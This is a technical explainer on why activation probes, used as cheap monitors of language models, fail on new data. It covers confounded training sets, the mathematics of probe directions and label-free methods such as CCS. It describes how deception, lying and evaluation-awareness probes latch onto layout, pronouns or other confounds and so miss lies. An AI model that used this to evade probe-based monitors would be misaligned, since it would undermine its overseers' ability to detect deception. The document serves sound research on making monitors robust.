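# Why Probes Fail on New Data: Confounded Training Sets and Out-of-Distribution Generalization

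## Probes, their training data and what generalization means

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from some of a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes the text. It returns a score for one property, such as whether a statement is true or whether a user's request is harmful. Researchers use probes to study what models represent, and AI companies have begun to use them as monitors that take little compute to run. Both uses depend on the probe working on texts that differ from its training data, and often it does not. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes for truth and lying on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Every probe scored above 0.95 on held-out examples from its own dataset, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. But one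 of them scored about 0.28 on plain true and false statements from other datasets, which means it usually ranked them in the wrong order.

### From labelled texts to a score

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the procedure for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. They start from a set of prompts, each with a label, harmful or harmless. They run every prompt through the language model once. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has its own activation, a vector of several thousand numbers. Kramár and colleagues keep the activations from one layer near the middle, so a prompt of $n$ tokens yields $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. A linear probe multiplies each vector by a fixed list of weights $w$ and averages the results:

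$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and the constant $b$, leaving the language model unchanged. When the probe is in use, a score above a chosen threshold triggers some response. The probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations.

Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in activation space, called the probe direction, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

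Some probes read the activation at a single token instead of averaging over tokens. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the full stop that ends a statement, because swapping activations between sentences suggested that the model stores information about the whole statement there. Other probes use the last token of the prompt.

Researchers also have to choose a layer. They usually train a probe at every layer and keep the best, but if they pick the one that performs best on the new dataset, that dataset's labels have already influenced the result. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, avoid this by selecting the layer with data from the training distribution only. They take the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over guessing is at least 95% of its advantage at the best layer.

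### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest method is the difference of class means. Average the activations of the positive examples to get $\mu_+$, average the negative ones to get $\mu_-$, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Linear discriminant analysis corrects this for the way activations vary inside each class. With $\Sigma$ as the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies around its class mean and which numbers vary together,

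$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, which average $(1, 0)$ for true statements and $(-1, 0)$ for false ones. Sentence length, which is unrelated to truth, shifts both numbers by the same amount, with variance 1. Each number also has independent noise with variance 0.1. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, so a probe using it scores statements by the first number alone, and length adds noise to that score. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a direction proportional to $(1, -0.91)$, which subtracts most of the second number from the first and nearly cancels the effect of length. If the variation is Gaussian, the share of true–false pairs in which the true statement scores higher rises from 91% to over 99.9%.

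The correction helps on new data only if length still moves both numbers together there. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the corrected version to test on held-out examples from the training dataset, and the plain difference of means everywhere else.

Logistic regression takes a different route. It turns the score into a probability, $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range 0 to 1, and searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss over the training examples:

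$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) points out that difference of means is the special case of linear discriminant analysis in which activations vary equally in all directions. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis when data is unlimited and both classes have the same covariance.

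Real data meet neither condition, and the three methods can find very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained all three on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would obey the developer or the user when their instructions conflict. At their best layers, the probes reached balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81 for difference of means, 0.97 for linear discriminant analysis and 0.92 for logistic regression. Yet the directions were close to perpendicular, with average cosine similarities of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30 for the three pairings (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). Many directions can separate the same examples, so a good score on those examples does not single out one direction, and probes that make the same predictions on one dataset can make different predictions on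 another.

### AUROC and accuracy

Most results in this field are reported as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, which is an easier definition to work with. For example, three positive and three negative examples make nine pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction of those pairs in which the positive example scores higher. The scores below are invented.

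| Test set | Positive scores | Negative scores | Pairs in order | AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 9, 8, 4 | 6, 2, 1 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 83% |
| New dataset, all scores 5 higher | 14, 13, 9 | 11, 7, 6 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 50% |
| New dataset, order mostly reversed | 6, 4, 1 | 9, 8, 2 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | 50% |

Accuracy is 50% on both new datasets, but for different reasons. In the second row, the ranking is intact, so a higher threshold would restore accuracy. In the third row, the probe's scores are still informative but tend to rank examples in the wrong order, so flipping the sign of every score would raise AUROC to 0.78. Discovering that the scores need flipping requires labelled examples from the new dataset.

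Accuracy also depends on the mix of classes, since a classifier that always answers "harmless" is 90% accurate when 90% of prompts are harmless. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, but it can overstate how well a monitor will work in practice. A deployed probe needs one threshold, fixed in advance, and AUROC doesn't measure whether that threshold still suits the new data.

### Held-out examples and new datasets

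The usual way to test a classifier is to split a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. This test is in-distribution because both parts come from the same source by the same process. Marks and Tegmark, for example, train on 80% of a dataset and test on the other 20%. When they test on a different dataset, which is an out-of-distribution test, they use all of it.

A held-out split is needed to detect memorising. When activations have more dimensions than there are training examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned by coin toss. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, and most of Ying and colleagues' datasets have about 1,200 examples.

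Scores on a randomly held-out test set cannot expose a confound, a property other than the target concept that correlates with the label in the training data. Suppose all the true statements in a dataset are short and all the false ones are long. A random split preserves this pattern in both the training and test sets, so a probe that reads length and a probe that reads truth give the same answer on every example. Even if length agrees with the label in 95% of examples rather than all of them, a probe that reads only length scores about 95% on the test set. The same probe scores 50% on a balanced dataset where length is unrelated to truth, and may score 5% where the correlation is reversed. A larger test set only makes the misleading 95% estimate more precise.

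*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images that followed this pattern but guessed when the positions changed, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all fitted the training data, so nothing in that data favoured shape, the rule the experimenters intended.

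Language datasets can be confounded in the same way. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate test questions from ordinary use, taking the test questions from well-known benchmarks and the ordinary use from users' chat messages. The probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the chat messages. Devbunova then had another model rewrite chat messages in the layout of a benchmark, and the probe labelled 94.5% of those as tests because it had relied on layout instead of the intended concept.

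The source of a text can also be confounded with its label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets to train detectors of malicious prompts. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a detector could label prompts from those eleven just by recognising the dataset. A logistic regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same sources. When Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912.

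Shuffling the labels, another common check, does not detect a confound. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues retrained on shuffled labels, accuracy dropped to about 0.50, which rules out a faulty procedure that gives high scores even on random labels. But shuffling removes the labels' correlation with both the confound and the concept, so the drop doesn't show which one the probe relied on. A more informative comparison was their classifier that was given no activations, only which instructions were in conflict, in what style and in which order. It reached 0.80, nearly as high as the difference-of-means probe.

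### What can change between datasets

"A new dataset" can differ from the old one in several ways, and most real cases mix them:

- Topic: the training statements concern cities, the new ones companies.
- Wording: the same content appears in formal prose, slang or clinical shorthand.
- Format: multiple-choice questions give way to free conversation, or short prompts to long ones. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.
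- Instruction: the text that tells the model how to behave changes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on pairs of contrasting instructions and found that the choice of pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance.
- Author of the text: the model being probed wrote the response itself (on-policy text), or a person, a script or another model did (off-policy text).
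- Difficulty: a researcher can label easy questions reliably and wants the probe for hard ones. Mallen and colleagues imitate this by training on the easiest quarter of a dataset and testing on the hardest.
- Model: the texts stay the same, but the activations come from another network, whose directions need not mean the same thing and whose vectors may not even have the same length.

A drop in AUROC between two datasets does not show which of these caused it. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate three of them. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, had a language model rewrite them in four styles, and probed four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters for whether the answer was correct. AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average from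 textbook prose to the other styles, and by about 0.03 on unseen medical specialties. It fell by 0.12 on one other collection of medical exam questions and by 0.21 on another. Recasting the second collection's questions in the original format showed that the difference in format did not explain the drop.

The loss from changing style is probably somewhat understated, because Mishra and colleagues report results from the best layer for each style, chosen on the test questions themselves, but kept the layer fixed for the other collections. Still, the larger drop came from whatever differs between collections besides style and specialty, which is hard to identify and therefore hard to control.

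### What a failed transfer leaves open

A probe may fail on a new dataset because the model has no general representation of the concept, only separate ones for separate settings. It may also fail because the training data led the probe to learn something else, even though a general representation exists.

One way to start separating the two is to train a fresh probe on the new dataset. If that probe also fails on held-out examples, the concept is probably not linearly readable, at least at that layer. Mallen and colleagues made this comparison with models they had fine-tuned to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts still recovered the right answers to hard questions with an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.87 in prompts where the model answered correctly, so almost all of the knowledge was still present.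 A logistic regression probe trained only on easy questions in the truthful prompts recovered less of it, covering 68% of the distance between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the truth. Most of this shortfall therefore came from the probe's failure to generalize.

A new probe trained on the new dataset may find a different direction, or a confound peculiar to that dataset. Ying and colleagues therefore tested whether a single direction works everywhere. Probes for factual and other kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. One probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a direction that covers every case does exist, but training on one dataset at a time had not found it.

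It is less clear how much this shows about the model. The joint probe was trained on examples from every kind of dataset in the test, so its success is in-distribution and gives little evidence that it would detect a kind of lying missing from its training data. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a direction that works on every dataset could also be a sum of several narrow ones, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. When they pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along the general direction, the model's preference for correct answers weakened slightly, whereas pushing along most of the narrow directions strengthened it.

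Successful transfer is also ambiguous, because two datasets can share a confound. If test questions are always laid out like a benchmark and ordinary requests are always laid out like a chat, a probe that relies on layout will transfer to new datasets without losing accuracy.

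## Why a probe follows the strongest correlate of its label

When a confound correlates with the label, a probe can reduce its training error by using the target concept, the confound, or a mixture of the two. The mixture depends on how far each property moves the activations, how closely the confound tracks the label, and the training method. With only two properties, we can calculate the mixture exactly.

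### A model with two features

Return to the truth probe whose training statements tend to be short when true and long when false. Let $y$ be $1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $s$ be $1$ for a short statement and $-1$ for a long one. Suppose that each activation is

$$x = a\,y\,u + b\,s\,v + \varepsilon$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $a$ and $b$ are how far truth and length move the activation, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Half the statements are true and half are short. The correlation between $y$ and $s$ in the training data is $\rho$, so length agrees with truth in a fraction $(1+\rho)/2$ of the examples.

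Among true statements $y$ is always 1, $s$ averages $\rho$ and the noise averages out, so the mean is $a\,u + \rho b\,v$. The mean of the false statements is the exact opposite. The difference-of-means direction is therefore, up to scale,

$$w_{\text{DM}} = a\,u + \rho b\,v$$

The probe weights length by its correlation with the label times the size of its effect on the activations. A loosely correlated confound with a large effect can therefore outweigh the target concept, even though the target matches the label perfectly.

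When the probe is tested on data with the pattern reversed, where true statements are long and false ones short ($s = -y$), its average score becomes $y(a^2 - \rho b^2)$. True statements therefore score lower on average than false ones whenever $\rho b^2$ exceeds $a^2$. The length term contains $b^2$ because $b$ affects both the probe's weight on length and the size of the length signal in each test statement.

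Linear discriminant analysis also divides each component by its variance within a class. Among true statements truth is constant, but length still varies unless $\rho = 1$, which adds $b^2(1-\rho^2)$ to the variance along $v$. The direction is then, again up to scale,

$$w_{\text{LDA}} = a\,u + \frac{\rho b\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + b^2(1-\rho^2)}\,v$$

For any probe with weight $a$ on truth and $c$ on length, the AUROC on the reversed data is

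$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(a^2 - bc)}{\sigma\sqrt{a^2 + c^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table uses $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, so length moves the activations twice as far as truth does. A counterexample is a training statement that breaks the pattern, such as a long true one.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Counterexamples | Same-source AUROC, difference of means | Same-source AUROC, discriminant analysis | Reversed AUROC, difference of means | Reversed AUROC, discriminant analysis |
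|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe that used only truth would score 0.92 on all of these test sets. When the correlation is perfect, a probe that also uses length scores 0.999 on test data from the same source, so a researcher who picks the probe with the best held-out score will pick the one that fails on data where the correlation is reversed.

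A few counterexamples help discriminant analysis much more than difference of means. They shift the class averages only in proportion to their number, so 5% of them lower the difference-of-means weight on length from 2 to 1.8. But each one lies 4 units away from most of its class along the length direction $v$, so the same 5% raise the variance along $v$ from 1 to 1.76, which cuts the discriminant weight on length from 2 to 1.02. With these values, discriminant analysis stops reversing the ranking once about 14% of the examples are counterexamples, while difference of means needs 37.5%.

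Both methods use length until the correlation is gone. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) proves a similar result for another two-feature model. In that model, the discriminant gives the spurious and reliable features weights of the same sign as long as the two features are positively correlated. When the correlation with length is perfect, discriminant analysis has no advantage, because length doesn't vary within a class.

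### Logistic regression and limited data

The table assumes unlimited data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared discriminant analysis with logistic regression on small simulated datasets. Each example had one target feature, one confound that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 dimensions of noise. Discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the confound with as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression gave the confound substantial weight until it had thousands of examples.

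Their explanation is that once logistic regression uses the confound to classify the 90% majority confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to the loss, so they no longer push the weights towards the target feature. The classifier can then fit the remaining 10% by memorising their noise.

When Li and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the target feature from 0.15 to 0.6, discriminant analysis lost its advantage and did worse than logistic regression on both the majority pattern and the counterexamples. Discriminant analysis divides by the variance, so if target and confound have the same scale, it gives the confound about 5% of the target's weight in the low-noise case and 80% in the high-noise case. The method favours whichever feature is most consistent within each class, which helps only if that feature is the target.

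The usual penalty on large weights also biases the probe. If a feature moves the activations a long way, a small weight on it is enough to separate the classes, and the penalty is small. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalised logistic regression therefore favours directions in which the data vary most. Gradient descent produces the same preference without a penalty when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, which is common when activations have thousands of dimensions.

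Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, which removes this preference. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which species correlates with background, whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the least accurately classified combination of bird and background. On MultiNLI, a language dataset in which negation words correlate with the label, it made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and may even be needed for the task. Whitening helps when the confound has a large effect on the activations and the target has a small one, but researchers often can't know in advance whether this is the case.

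### Thirty-seven features in competition

Experiments published in August 2026 measured which properties of real text have the larger effect. The author chose 37 binary features, including language, formality, passive voice and lying, and compared them in pairs. For language and code, the training set contained only Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. Either feature alone predicted every label, so $\rho$ was 1. The test set contained the other two combinations, Spanish prose and English code, for which the two features predict opposite labels. A classifier trained on the first set sorted the test passages by language.

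Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, drawing both classes from the same list of topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each passage for both features. Of the 666 possible feature pairs, 663 allowed all four combinations. The author trained on each pair twice, the second time with the pairing swapped (English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The author compared two methods: linear probes on activations averaged over the passage, and fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model's weights until it outputs the right label.

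The margin $D(A,B)$ of a contest is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows feature $A$ over feature $B$ on the two test combinations. The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The author then gave every feature a single strength $S$, chosen so that

$$D(A,B) \approx S_A - S_B$$

Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Each player has one rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result. To test the strengths, the author left out one pair at a time, refitted the strengths on the rest and predicted the missing contest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the predicted margins scored 0.85 for probes and 0.74 for fine-tuning. The predicted winner was correct in 96.5% of pairs for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning.

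The two-feature model predicts this pattern. At $\rho = 1$, the difference-of-means score on the test combinations averages $a^2 - b^2$, with one term for each feature. Training on the swapped pairing gives the same margin, and in the experiments almost all the cases where the swap changed the winner involved fine-tuning. The author makes the same argument and notes that it is approximate for the experiment's probes, which used logistic regression with a strong penalty.

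If the argument is right, a feature's strength should depend on how far it moves the average activation. This held for probes, where even odd features, such as text in capitals or a random string of characters inserted once, were about as strong as their effect on the activations implied. The relationship was much weaker for fine-tuning, and the author could not establish why.

Language and leetspeak, a spelling style that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one test, every training example of lying was written in the first person. The classifier then labelled a third-person passage by its use of the third person, with a margin of 8 nats, even though every sentence in it was false.

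Part of this weakness probably comes from the averaging, since language and spelling affect almost every word, while a lie may depend on a few words and on facts outside the text. But making the weaker feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, moved the probes by only 0.22 nats on average, compared with margins of 5 to 20 nats in decisive contests. It changed the winner in only one of 663 pairs. The same change moved fine-tuned models by about 3.7 nats. The weakness also did not depend much on the layer, since lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI ranked near the bottom throughout the network.

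In another experiment, each passage followed an instruction to classify it by the wanted feature and ignore everything else. Fine-tuned models moved towards the named feature in the large majority of cases. Probes barely moved, because the activations on the passage hardly changed. The instruction can affect a probe only through those activations, and the probe's training labels still fit both features equally well. Fine-tuning trains the model's answer to the whole prompt, and the instruction can change that answer without changing how the model represents the passage.

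When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

Using larger models changed the probe results very little. On a sample of 100 pairs, the ranking of features by probe strength correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings from four other models, the largest being Qwen3-32B. On Qwen3.6-27B, the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, harmful advice most of all, and naming the wanted feature worked even for lying. The gains for probes were generally smaller.

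The author reports that an AI system ran most of the experiments to the author's designs and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The author worries most about how the passages were generated. Passage length was matched in the test combinations but not in the training ones, though length alone predicted the winner only 53% of the time. A predictor that used only the passages' vocabulary was right about 67% of the time, so differences in wording explain some of the ranking.

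The probe results are more credible than the rest because they closely match the two-feature model. But they describe the worst case, a perfect correlation, where the training data provide no basis for favoring the target over the other feature. Real training sets often contain some counterexamples, and the ranking does not show how many are needed to overcome a given difference in feature strength.

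### Probes trained without labels

One response to confounded labels is to train the probe without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method for this called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). The method was appealing because a probe trained on human labels might learn what people believe instead of what the model represents as true.

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both versions and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the final word. The probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

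$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises the probe for giving both versions 0.5, which would not distinguish between them. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss by tracking any two-valued property of the question. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If the probe outputs $p^+ = h$ for the "yes" version of the question and $p^- = 1 - h$ for the "no" version, the consistency and confidence terms are both zero, the lowest possible loss. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that training would find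 it or that a linear probe could express it.

Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains probes without labels, often produces a probe for an irrelevant feature of the prompt. They prompted Chinchilla-70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. Two simpler label-free methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also found the word. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes may detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer, rather than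 represent her beliefs.

The added words had no correlation with the correct answers. In the two-feature model, a difference-of-means probe gives such a feature no weight, because $\rho = 0$, and in these experiments logistic regression with correct labels continued to work well. Principal component analysis finds only the direction of greatest variance, which is the distractor's whenever $b$ exceeds $a$. Without labels, a confound can therefore mislead a probe even if it is uncorrelated with the correct answers, as long as it is prominent enough.

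A less artificial test gave more mixed results. In example questions placed before the real one, Alice, who disliked capitalism, answered correctly except when the topic was a company. Almost half the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, but the other label-free methods stayed accurate. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

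Laurito and colleagues also explained how a random word can mislead CCS even though it appears in both halves of a contrast pair and should cancel out. A model may represent combinations of features, such as "ends in Banana and says positive", which differ between the halves. Their remedy is to group similar pairs and normalise each group separately. With distracting words in the prompts, this raised CCS accuracy on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, while logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. They acknowledge that the remedy cannot separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge it represents a character as having.

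*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) later traced the preference for prominent features to the second term of the CCS loss. This term rewards extreme scores, which are easiest to produce along directions of high variance. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each term alone, using five datasets on which CCS worked well. Average accuracy was 81% to 100% with only the second term, but 60% to 70% with only the first, which was meant to capture the logic of truth.

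Choosing the most prominent difference within each pair works well when that difference is truth. Truth was not the most prominent difference in COPA, a set of questions about the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem replaced CCS with a calculation that returns a ranked list of candidate directions. The first direction separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, such as "His guests were gracious" from "His guests went hungry". The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe, but identifying it as the useful direction requires labels or inspection of the examples.

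Newer label-free methods that don't use probes have the same limit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from the others. The method did no better than guessing when tested on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model had no basis for predicting.

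Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on Llama-3.1-8B, including probes trained with labels on an easy task, comparing the size of two numbers, and then applied to a harder one. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem after a character in the prompt had agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that more prominent distractors reduce accuracy more.

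In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's predictions agreed more closely with the statements' political leaning than with their accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components, but Canavan and colleagues found that combining predictors did not help reliably across their tests. They measured all these failures by comparing predictions with correct answers, but these methods are meant for cases where people cannot judge the answers, so that comparison would not be possible.

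## Negation, plausibility and familiarity in true/false datasets

Researchers usually train truth probes on short factual statements because they can label them confidently and generate thousands of them from templates. Templates keep most accidental differences out of a dataset, but they also hold fixed some things that vary in ordinary text, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not", and they leave in properties that nearly coincide with truth.

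### How the statements are built

Several later studies reuse Marks and Tegmark's datasets. One dataset fills the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with cities of more than 500,000 people, and includes one true and one false statement for each city. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. If they had picked countries evenly, most statements ending in "China", which has many large cities, would have been true, and a probe could have scored well using only the country name.

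Another dataset has 354 statements of the form "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". Two more have 1,980 statements each comparing number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one using "larger than" and the other "smaller than". The city and translation datasets have negated copies, with "not" inserted and every label flipped.

In the city and translation datasets, truth goes with how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to it:

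| Dataset | A true example | Correlation of truth with log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Paris is in France. | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | The city of Paris is not in Japan. | −0.63 |
| Translations | The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'. | 0.95 |
| Translations, negated | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | −0.89 |

The sign changes because the model still expects "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that word makes the statement false. The number comparisons are also confounded, because "larger than" statements are true, and "smaller than" statements are false, exactly when the first number is larger.

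### Probes that fail on "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested truth probes on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small four-layer neural network, and trained it on activations from LLaMA-30B. The training statements covered topics such as animals, cities and inventions, and few contained a negation. Depending on the LLaMA layer used, the probes correctly labelled 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, a topic left out of training. Their accuracy was 37% to 41% on negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

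A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same label as the original, so its accuracy would fall to about 18%. The real probes did better than that but still scored below 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, even though the probes had now trained on the affirmative version of every test statement. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature other than truth that correlates with truth in the training data.

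Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from the Llama-2 models along the directions of greatest variance and compared the axes that separate true from false in different datasets. In Llama-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, so the direction can reverse even without the word "not". In Llama-2-70B, the two datasets shared a direction. The axes for city statements and their negations changed similarly across the layers of Llama-2-13B. They were opposite in the early layers, roughly perpendicular further on, and aligned in later layers.

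Marks and Tegmark proposed that the model represents two features at once. One, such as truth, correlates with the label in the same way in both datasets, while the other, such as a close association between the city and the country, has a correlation that changes sign. If this is right, training on statements together with their opposites should help, because the second feature then stops predicting the label. It did help in their experiments, though adding negated cities to the city statements improved accuracy mainly on negated translations. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison labelled over 95% of the translation statements correctly in the two larger models.

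### One direction for truth and one that flips

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into an explicit model. Let $\tau$ be $1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$, the polarity, be $1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ is approximately

$$a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

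Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation of the dataset, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction whose relation to truth depends on polarity. The product $\tau p$ is the truth value of the claim with "not" removed. For "Paris is not in France", both $\tau$ and $p$ are $-1$, so the product is $1$, which is the truth value of "Paris is in France".

On affirmative statements $p$ is always 1, so $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are the same number. A difference-of-means probe trained only on these statements therefore learns, up to scale,

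$$w = t_G + t_P$$

Its score on a negated statement, after subtracting the dataset average, is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot \tau\,(t_G - t_P) = \tau\,\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

The ranking therefore reverses exactly when $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. If they have equal length, the probe performs at chance. These cases match what Marks and Tegmark saw. Affirmative and negated statements separate in nearly opposite directions when $t_P$ is much longer, in perpendicular directions when the lengths are equal, and in nearly the same direction when $t_G$ is much longer.

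The table gives the scores without noise when $t_G$ has length 1, $t_P$ has length 1.5 and the two are perpendicular.

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Score after training on affirmative statements | Score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.25 | 1 |
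| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.25 | −1 |

If a training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and half of each group is true, $\tau p$ no longer correlates with the label. The $t_P$ terms cancel, so the difference of means is $2t_G$. If only a fraction $q$ of the statements are negated, the probe learns $t_G + (1-2q)\,t_P$, which is the two-feature model from the previous section with a correlation of $1-2q$. With the lengths in the table, the probe ranks false negations above true ones until about 28% of the training statements are negated. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second experiment the share was about 3%, which may be why the extra data helped so little. But their probes were not linear, so the formula applies only loosely.

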